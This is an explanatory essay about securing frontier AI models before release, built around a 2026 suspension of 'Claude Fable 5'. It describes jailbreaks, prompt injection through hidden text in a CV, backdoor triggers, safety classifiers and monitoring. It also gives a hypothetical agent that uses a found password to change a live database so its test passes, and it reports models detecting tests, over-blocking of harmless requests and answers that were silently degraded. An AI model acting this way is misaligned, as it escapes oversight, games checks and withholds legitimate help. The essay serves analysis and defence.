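# Can frontier AI models trained as black boxes be secured well enough to release?

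## What securing a frontier model means, and why training leaves it unverified

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for every customer. The government apparently acted because of one reported way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that probably no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

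Fable 5 is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. These models write software, answer graduate-level questions in chemistry or law, and increasingly operate computers for users. Securing one means preventing people from using those abilities to cause harm, and preventing the model itself from doing damage that nobody asked for. Any complicated software poses similar problems, but they are worse for frontier models because training produces a working system whose behaviour nobody specified in detail. The developers then have to experiment to find out how it behaves.

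### How developers make a frontier model

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. They determine how strongly each simple calculating unit in a network affects the units in the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes how the weights get their values.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network huge quantities of text, and often images and sound. For each stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that can continue almost any text,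 including text about making weapons if the developers did not filter that out of the data.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever in the model produced a rewarded output and weakens whatever produced a penalised one. The reward can come from human judgements about which answer is better or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Refusals come mostly from post-training. Developers reward the model for declining a sample of dangerous requests and hope that it will also decline dangerous requests outside the sample. They alternate between training and testing until the test results satisfy them.

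Developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave and use them to guide the choice of training examples and rewards, but nothing forces the finished model to follow those documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies two ways training can fail to produce the intended behavior. The training objective captures only part of what developers intend (predicting the next word differs from being accurate and helpful), and safety training may not carry over to inputs unlike those it covered, such as requests in a language that was rare in the training data.

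Ordinary software also fails often, but programmers can trace its flaws to specific lines of code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses SQL injection, one of the best-understood flaws in computing. A website takes what a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a command for its database. If a malicious visitor types a command instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor can then read or change everything in the database. The fix is a parameterised query, which tells the database engine which part is the command and which part is data, so that the engine cannot run the data, whatever the visitor types. A programmer can replace the vulnerable line and rerun the test, and the repair covers every possible input, including the ones nobody thought of. Websites were slow to adopt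 this fix, and attacks became rare only after years of breaches and a peak around 2010.

A trained model has no faulty line of code that a developer can find and fix. Testers who find a phrasing that gets past a safeguard learn that it failed, but not why, which components were responsible, or what to change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attributes this limitation to all purely behavioural testing. The developer can add the failed case to the next round of training or put a filter in front of the model. But retraining changes weights that other behaviour also depends on, so the earlier tests need to be run again, and success on the reported phrasing is weak evidence that the safeguard will hold against the next one.

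### Two senses of "black box"

People call these models black boxes, and they mean two different things by it.

In one sense, black-box training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well, which produces a mechanism that nobody designed or can fully read. The model has billions or trillions of weights and spreads what it has learned across many of them, so researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Having every weight does not help much, since the developer has them all and cannot read the model either.

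The other meaning of "black box" concerns what a person is permitted to see. Someone with black-box access can send a model inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see the weights or the intermediate calculations. Most outside evaluators currently work this way, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on AI companies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also describes grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the internals, and white-box access, which gives the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development records.

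A company can sign a contract giving outside evaluators white-box access to a model, but this won't make the weights legible. Deeper access does let evaluators do more. Anyone who argues that it would settle whether a model is secure, however, has to explain what evaluators would then be able to read.

### Four things a secure model would do

The word "security" covers at least four properties here, and a model can have one without the others.

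The first is resistance to misuse. For example, a model might refuse to help with a chemical weapon, then comply when the user rewords the request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattack. The difference matters a lot in the argument over Fable 5, because Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks but says that its testers had found no universal one.

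Resistance to hijacking is a separate matter because the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. Its resemblance to the database flaw misleads people. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give it less authority. Both measures help, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good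 chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

*SoK* (2026), a study of the forms such attacks take, reports broad agreement among researchers that prompt injection is in practice "not solvable, only containable". It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. A person browsing would rarely encounter one, but that rate is less reassuring for software that reads pages in bulk and has access to somebody's email.

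The third property is the absence of planted behaviour. Suppose someone tampers with a coding assistant's training data so that it writes sound code until a secret phrase appears in the request, then inserts a security hole. This is a backdoor (some researchers say trojan), and ordinary testing will miss it unless a tester happens to type the phrase. Backdoors are also hard to find with access to the model's internals. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) worked on a model of 1.4 billion weights with full white-box access, using data from a 2023 competition whose organisers had planted the trigger phrases. Search methods produced substitute phrases that set off the planted behaviour about 99% of the time, but they recovered hardly any of the real triggers, with recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of 0.14. The model was tiny by frontier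 standards, and Maloyan hypothesises that the gap widens with size.

Last, a secure model takes only the actions its operator authorised. This matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools such as a browser or a command line and left to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test in one folder of a company's code might find a password in a settings file, use it to log in to the live customer database, and change the records so that the test passes. No attacker would be involved. The agent would have finished the task, as its training rewarded it for doing, in a way nobody had thought to forbid.

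Theft of the weights is a fifth concern. Preventing it is mostly a matter of conventional security (locks, logins, staff vetting), but theft defeats the first property, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away and run the model without its filters.

### What a clean test shows

Calling a model secure is a claim about every input anyone might send it, but tests can show only that the version tested resisted the attacks the testers tried. Proving security would require a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the output stays acceptable for every input in a defined set. Even that guarantee would apply only to the chosen set and definition of "acceptable". A model could in principle be secure without anyone being able to know it. Products in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified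 assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The evidence therefore comes from tests, and statistics limits what a test without failures can support. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures appear, setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Drug regulators rely on this rule because a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A thousand trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a million daily requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million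 takes three million trials without a failure.

Tests of ordinary size can still provide a good deal of evidence about common failures, but almost none about rare ones, and catastrophic failures may well be rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, meaning no observed failures, should move an open-minded reader who is deciding whether a model has a given failure rate or half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times more likely to come from the safer model, which is good evidence. If both rates are ten times lower, it is only 1.3 times more likely. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in favor of the safer model once failures are rarer than about one in 70,000.

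Researchers can estimate failure rates that are too low to measure directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer and found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This made it possible to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt when repeated sampling would take too much compute. Both methods help a developer who wants to know how often ordinary use will go wrong. But an estimate of overall prevalence still needs a reference distribution, which is an assumption about what people will type. With that distribution fixed, direct testing loses resolution where events become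 rare, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes.

An attacker doesn't have to draw prompts from the distribution used for testing. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A test of a million randomly chosen prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate, three in a million, will be correct. But it doesn't limit the success rate of someone searching for a prompt that works. An attacker uses each reply to choose the next prompt, so the attempts are not independent, and stops searching when one succeeds. From then on, the safeguards can fail nearly 100% of the time for that attacker, who can also share the prompt with other people. Even a prompt that works one time in 10,000 is useful to someone willing to send it 10,000 times.

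Maloyan shows how effective search can be with black-box access alone. An automated attack that repeatedly refined its own attempts succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) used to grade other models' answers. This was an easy target, and the figure does not carry over to a frontier model behind several filters. The result still illustrates a point that Kaur states formally, that a failure rate depends on both the model and the attack method. Changing the method changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

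The sensible response is red-teaming, in which testers also search for failures by attacking the system, so that they find them before others do. Kaur gives an illustrative case of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If that campaign fails once, it provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. But this calculation depends on the two percentages, and nobody knows them for a new model facing attackers who have not yet started. Red-teaming is also less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common. Thousands of trials may then all reflect one learned way of behaving in tests, and counting them as independent would badly overstate the evidence.

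People disagree about how to handle release under these conditions. Some would allow no release without proof of security. Others, including Anthropic, think layered safeguards can be good enough. A third group would limit who may use the model and what it is allowed to do, rather than rely on it to behave well. They differ on five questions: whether anyone can prove a trained model secure, whether attacks on deployed safeguards have become too difficult for most attackers, whether anyone can find hidden behaviour in a trained model, whether holding a model back lowers the risk, and what standard a release should have to meet.

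## The case for no release without proof

The strictest view on release is that a developer should keep back any model that could help cause a catastrophe until somebody can show that it won't. Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order, that the same standard would halt every new deployment, doesn't trouble the people who hold this view, since many of them would accept a halt for the most capable models. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, goes like this:

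1. If one successful misuse of a model, or one unauthorised action by it, could kill a huge number of people, society should tolerate only a tiny chance of success per attempt.
2. Testing cannot show that the chance is that small.
3. A proof could show it, but nobody can yet prove anything of the kind about the weights that training produces.
4. So developers should hold such models back until they can supply a proof or build the systems in some other way.

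The first premise narrows the argument a lot by excluding any model whose worst plausible failure is a rude answer or a stolen customer list. The conclusion also depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics had to show that a model is dangerous, missing evidence would favour release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

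### How small the chance would have to be

Here is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups a year make a serious attempt to use a model for mass killing, that each success would kill 10 million people, and that society will tolerate 100 expected deaths a year from this source. Write *N* for the attempts, *L* for the deaths per success and *D* for the tolerated deaths. The chance of success per attempt, *p*, must then satisfy

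*p* ≤ *D* / (*N* × *L*) = 100 / (1,000 × 10,000,000) = 1 in 100 million.

By the rule of three, supporting that bound with 95% confidence takes about 3*NL*/*D* trials without a single failure, which is 300 million. The answer moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Serious attempts a year | Deaths if one succeeds | Highest tolerable success rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
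| 100 | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A developer could manage the situation described in the bottom row of the table. But nobody knows which row describes a given model, and people who disagree about requiring proof before release often disagree about which row applies.

The safeguards can also fail more often than *p*, because *p* is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. An attacker who gets past them still has to obtain materials, do the practical work and avoid the police. If only one attacker in 1,000 could finish the job with the model's full help, the safeguards in the top row could fail once in 100,000 attempts, and 300,000 trials without a failure would be enough. The strict figure therefore fits models whose help would be nearly sufficient by itself, or agents that could do the damage without a human accomplice. Defenders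 of the argument can answer that one in 1,000 is a guess, and that the share rises as models improve.

### What engineers learned about testing for rare failures

The second premise is much older than frontier AI. In 1993, two papers concluded that no one could demonstrate the reliability required of software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Both dealt with ordinary programs, written line by line, with no attacker involved.

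*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. One copy of that system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

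Testers can try to shorten this by extrapolating. They find a bug, fix it, measure the improvement and project the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new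 fault, and confidence in the repaired version requires another long run without failures. Retraining a model to block a reported jailbreak has the same two problems.

Redundancy adds less reliability than a simple calculation suggests, because redundant programs don't fail independently. Suppose three teams write three versions of a program, and the majority answer wins. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Testing can't establish independence at the reliability levels that matter, since engineers could run a system for 100 years, see no joint failure,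 and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred. Anyone who multiplies together the failure rates of several AI safeguards is also assuming that they fail independently.

That leaves the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows nothing about a method's success rate, and then sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If an AI company's last ten models all met the required standard, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not. The formula also assumes that the eleventh resembles the other ten, which is doubtful when the company is building it to do more.

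Their most general result is that, if an observer has no earlier reason for confidence, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has even odds of running that long again. Someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, more or less has to believe the million-hour figure before testing.

These results don't fully apply to frontier models. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in real use but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing shrinks to 16 days. Frontier models are somewhat similar, because serious attacks are rare compared with the speed of testing and a developer can run many copies at once. If 10,000 copies each finished a trial every ten seconds, 300 million trials would take three and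 a half days.

Testing fails because each trial would have to represent a skilled attacker who adapts to what the model does, not because of the number of trials. If each trial took an expert an hour, 300 million would need about 150,000 working years. Automated attacks take far less expert time, but then the bound covers only the automated attacks that the developer ran. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and that users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also note that a good safety record can stop applying when people change their behaviour, as when a self-driving car completes a million safe miles and human drivers then learn to bully it. The second premise still holds, though mainly because of adversaries, whom the 1993 papers did not have to consider.

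### Grown, not crafted

The third premise is that proof is unavailable for trained weights. When engineers prove things about software, they have usually designed it with proof in mind. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that formal verification is tractable only if the system's design suits it, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting components whose joint failures are simple to model. Frontier models meet neither condition.

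Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe this as "Grown, Not Crafted", the title of a chapter in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, the chapter's online companion, they write that AIs are code running on computers but are "unlike traditional handcrafted software" and violate assumptions people usually make about human inventions. One natural assumption is that somebody knows what each part is for. A bridge designer can explain every beam, but a model's developer can't explain every weight.

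This supports the third premise well, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. People relied on yeast and guard dogs for thousands of years without knowing how either worked, because they had long experience of them and neither could do unlimited damage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for danger depends on capability as well as ignorance. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they claim that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They want governments to stop anyone from building it, and MIRI's governance team helped them draft a treaty. Withholding a finished model from the public would be too late for them, because they think building it is the dangerous step.

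### Building something that can carry a proof

Other advocates of proof want to keep building powerful AI but build it differently. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Their main argument is that even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people could let an untrusted AI search for a proof and use a small, simple checker to confirm it. They write that anyone who wants to be sure that an AGI never invents a bioweapon should make that a requirement and "never run versions that don't provably obey".

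They propose using neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then having AI rewrite those algorithms as conventional code that carries a proof of its compliance. Industry would then build chips and operating systems that will not run powerful software without such a proof. The systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, whose workings "appear far too messy" to verify. The checks would extend to equipment. In a plot to release an engineered virus, the design software, data centre, DNA synthesiser and drone would each require a proof of safety before operating.

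Tegmark and Omohundro call for a "security mindset", and an example from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue on computer security, helps explain its appeal. A computer stores its users' passwords in a file that an attacker might steal. One character suggests encrypting the file. The other replies that the computer must then store the decryption key, which the attacker might also steal, and that a better design would check passwords without storing them. People who demand proof see a filter in front of a dangerous model in much the same way as the encrypted file, because the dangerous ability is still there and the attacker has one more thing to get past.

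Dalrymple and colleagues are less hostile to neural networks. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification, given the world model. In one of their examples, an AI decides which genetic sequences a laboratory may synthesise. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the verifier checks that the risk from each sequence is below a conservative limit.

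The certificate can give a sound upper bound on the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing perfect safety. One proposed scale ranks verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for a person to check. Automated red-teaming that sees only inputs and outputs is at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

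Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Meeting the illustration's one-in-100-million target over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about one in 100 billion, and grounds for believing that number. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit, so that a regulator can dispute them.

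The programme would let developers produce the AI at its core by any method. They could keep using a trained network that nobody can interpret, provided that the verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. That is easier to picture for a DNA synthesiser than for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would formalise the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the person and the world. A rule of no release without proof would therefore restrict general-purpose assistants most, and these are the products that frontier developers sell. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a portfolio of research in which testing and partial guarantees improve safety before the theory is finished, rather than recommending that everything wait for it.

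The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that even if someone built a safe system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, and who suspects that any provable design would need an infeasible amount of computing. If they are right, requiring proof amounts to a permanent ban on the systems it covers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI itself to make proofs routine, so for them the same rule would delay release only until those proofs are available. How burdensome the rule would be depends largely on whether such proofs are feasible, a technical question that remains in dispute.

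### Aircraft, drugs and ordinary software

People fly, take medicines and bank online without a proof that any of these is safe. Society would have none of them if it had insisted on a proof, so it seems odd to demand one only for AI.

Aviation supports this objection better than its critics might expect. Airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, but Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure excludes software faults. For decades, passengers have trusted their lives to software that nobody had shown to be as reliable as the rest of the aircraft is required to be. Butler and Finelli saw two options, lowering the requirement or giving up on establishing it by experiment, and found neither appealing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard,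 also recognise that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Drug approval is no better a precedent for requiring proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process, but that process relies on clinical trials, which are statistical tests, so a rule modelled on it would be less demanding than their scheme.

Defenders of the proof requirement reply that these products differ from frontier models because engineers understand how the products fail, nobody is searching for their weak points, and any one failure does limited harm. Each claim is true of some of the products.

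Engineers understand how bridges and wings fail better than they understand how AI fails. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers can identify the stress on a beam, make the beam stronger than it needs to be, and change a trusted design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can do much less of this with software, because a program can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all the neighbouring ones, with no load to measure and no safety margin to add. The contrast with AI is therefore weak for flight software, and also for drugs, since doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is poorly understood.

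Drugs and aircraft differ from AI models because side effects and most aircraft failures, such as metal fatigue, involve no intelligent opponent who looks for weak points and changes tactics after a failed attempt. Their past performance can therefore predict their future performance. Ordinary software does face such opponents, and it is released anyway. According to lecture notes for a computer security course at MIT, nobody gets the defences right on the first try, and the practical method is to design, watch the attacks and update.

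That method needs a first failure that people can survive, so it depends mostly on harm being limited. In 2001, badly engineered software in a certified radiation-therapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses. The failure was terrible, but it was confined to one clinic's patients. For airliners, Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that the one-in-a-billion standard leaves roughly a 10% chance of one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With 300 people on board, that is 30 expected deaths. If the failure killed 10 million people instead, the same reliability would mean a million expected deaths.

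How much risk is acceptable also depends on what a product replaces. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often. Releasing a model that prevents more deaths than it causes might be acceptable for a similar reason, but this is much harder to defend if the model could cause a single disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

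The reply therefore works for a model that could contribute to mass death in one step, before anyone could react, but not for one whose misuse would look like the cybercrime that society already lives with. How a developer releases the model also matters. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for every customer, much as a regulator can ground a fleet, which limits the harm if somebody notices the misuse early enough. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so if the model is sufficiently dangerous, the comparison with aircraft does very little to support releasing it.

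## The case that layered safeguards are enough

Defenders of layered safeguards expect some jailbreaks to succeed, and aim to limit the harm and fix the cause. Their approach, usually called defence in depth, stacks several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to counter misuse. In its June statement, Anthropic said it had aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to quickly detect and shut down any that succeeded. It claimed that this made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

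The argument is strongest for harms that require a lot of help from the model. Someone trying to build a biological weapon needs many correct answers over weeks or months, and a narrow jailbreak supplies only a few of them. If each answer took ten hours of jailbreaking, 50 answers would take 500 hours. Many people who would have used a freely available assistant would give up long before that.

Monitoring can also offset some of the advantage attackers get from needing only one successful attempt, because every failed attempt risks detection. If each failed attempt independently carries a 2% chance of a ban, an attacker has an 87% chance of losing the account within 100 failed attempts (1 − 0.98^100). This is less effective if the attacker can practise on another model or open new accounts at will, and it doesn't stop an attack that works the first time.

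Developers can also repair the safeguards after an attack. Defenders of layered safeguards therefore ask how much harm attackers can do before the developer notices and responds, rather than whether a successful attack exists, which is the test used by people who demand proof.

### What each layer does

Refusal training comes first because it changes the model itself. OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional AI both use AI systems to produce training feedback from written principles, which reduces the need for human grading. Users can get around refusal training by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers. Someone who can retrain the model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo its refusal training. Training the model harder against each new phrasing can make it refuse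 legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to do this or train a model specially for it, which takes longer to build but usually costs less to run. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden content, which an AI system generates from a written description of both called a "constitution". A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can stop the answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that checks each answer together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous as a reply to what the user asked.

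That check takes a lot of compute, so developers screen with a lighter one first. OpenAI runs a fast classifier that flags topics such as biology, and applies a heavier check only to those conversations. Anthropic screens with a probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model, and probes may miss examples more complex than those in their training data.

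Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. An attacker can spread harmless-looking pieces of a task over several accounts, and a classifier that scores one exchange at a time will pass each piece. Reviewing logs later can reveal the pattern. Human reviewers may also judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers to read their conversations. OpenAI has also monitored the written reasoning of its o1 model for signs of deception, but this works only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

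If the logs show repeated suspicious requests, the developer can suspend the account, then ban it, and report serious cases to the police. Without identity checks, a banned user can sign up again. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks before criminals find them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer should also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what an inexperienced attacker might pay.

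The last layer is rapid retraining, in which the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data for the model and its classifiers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper does this every 24 hours. Anthropic trained a new classifier after the report that led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate against the reported technique at over 99%, but that figure doesn't measure how well it stops unreported techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

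### How Fable 5's cyber classifiers work

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore have to make that model safe enough to offer to everyone, rather than only to a small group of defenders.

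Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.)

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block for now |
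| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing security logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and even a better-trained classifier often can't determine either from the text. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it can limit access to people it has reason to trust.

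Any classifier that blocks borderline requests will block many innocent people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 100,000 harmless requests. Even if it catches every harmful request, about 99 of every 100 blocks will be mistakes.

Two-stage screening reduces mistaken refusals, because the first stage can flag requests generously without refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Based on their combined score, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. At that rate, the service in the example would block 5,000 requests. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for an earlier version of its classifiers,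 but a rebuilt version of that system in the Cunningham paper flagged only 0.073%, so the new design may explain less of the improvement than the first comparison suggests. These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber misuse is probably harder to separate from ordinary use, since so many customers use the model to write and fix software.

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which it blocks. Anthropic deliberately sets the cutoff low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. If lowering the cutoff in the example above raised the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99% and false positives from 1% to 3%, it would stop 40 more harmful requests and block about 200,000 more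 harmless ones. Blocking 5,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped would be absurd for petty fraud, but could be reasonable for an attack on a power grid.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may unblock only harmless requests inside the margin, so the attacker still can't get help with an exploit. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this minor kind. From outside, though, a minor jailbreak looks much like a serious one, because in both cases the model does something its safeguards normally block. Telling them apart requires judging the content, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome.

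When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user receives a notice. This makes a false positive much less disruptive, since a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer, if perhaps a worse one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's figure that the fallback happens in under 5% of sessions, counting biology and chemistry as well as cyber. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above.

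Customers still noticed the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes them as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. It also reports a backlash against a related measure: Anthropic silently worsened answers to some requests for help with training frontier models. Critics said they could no longer trust the answers, and Anthropic switched to openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic can adjust the margin as it learns more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the biology classifier block far fewer benign requests than at launch.

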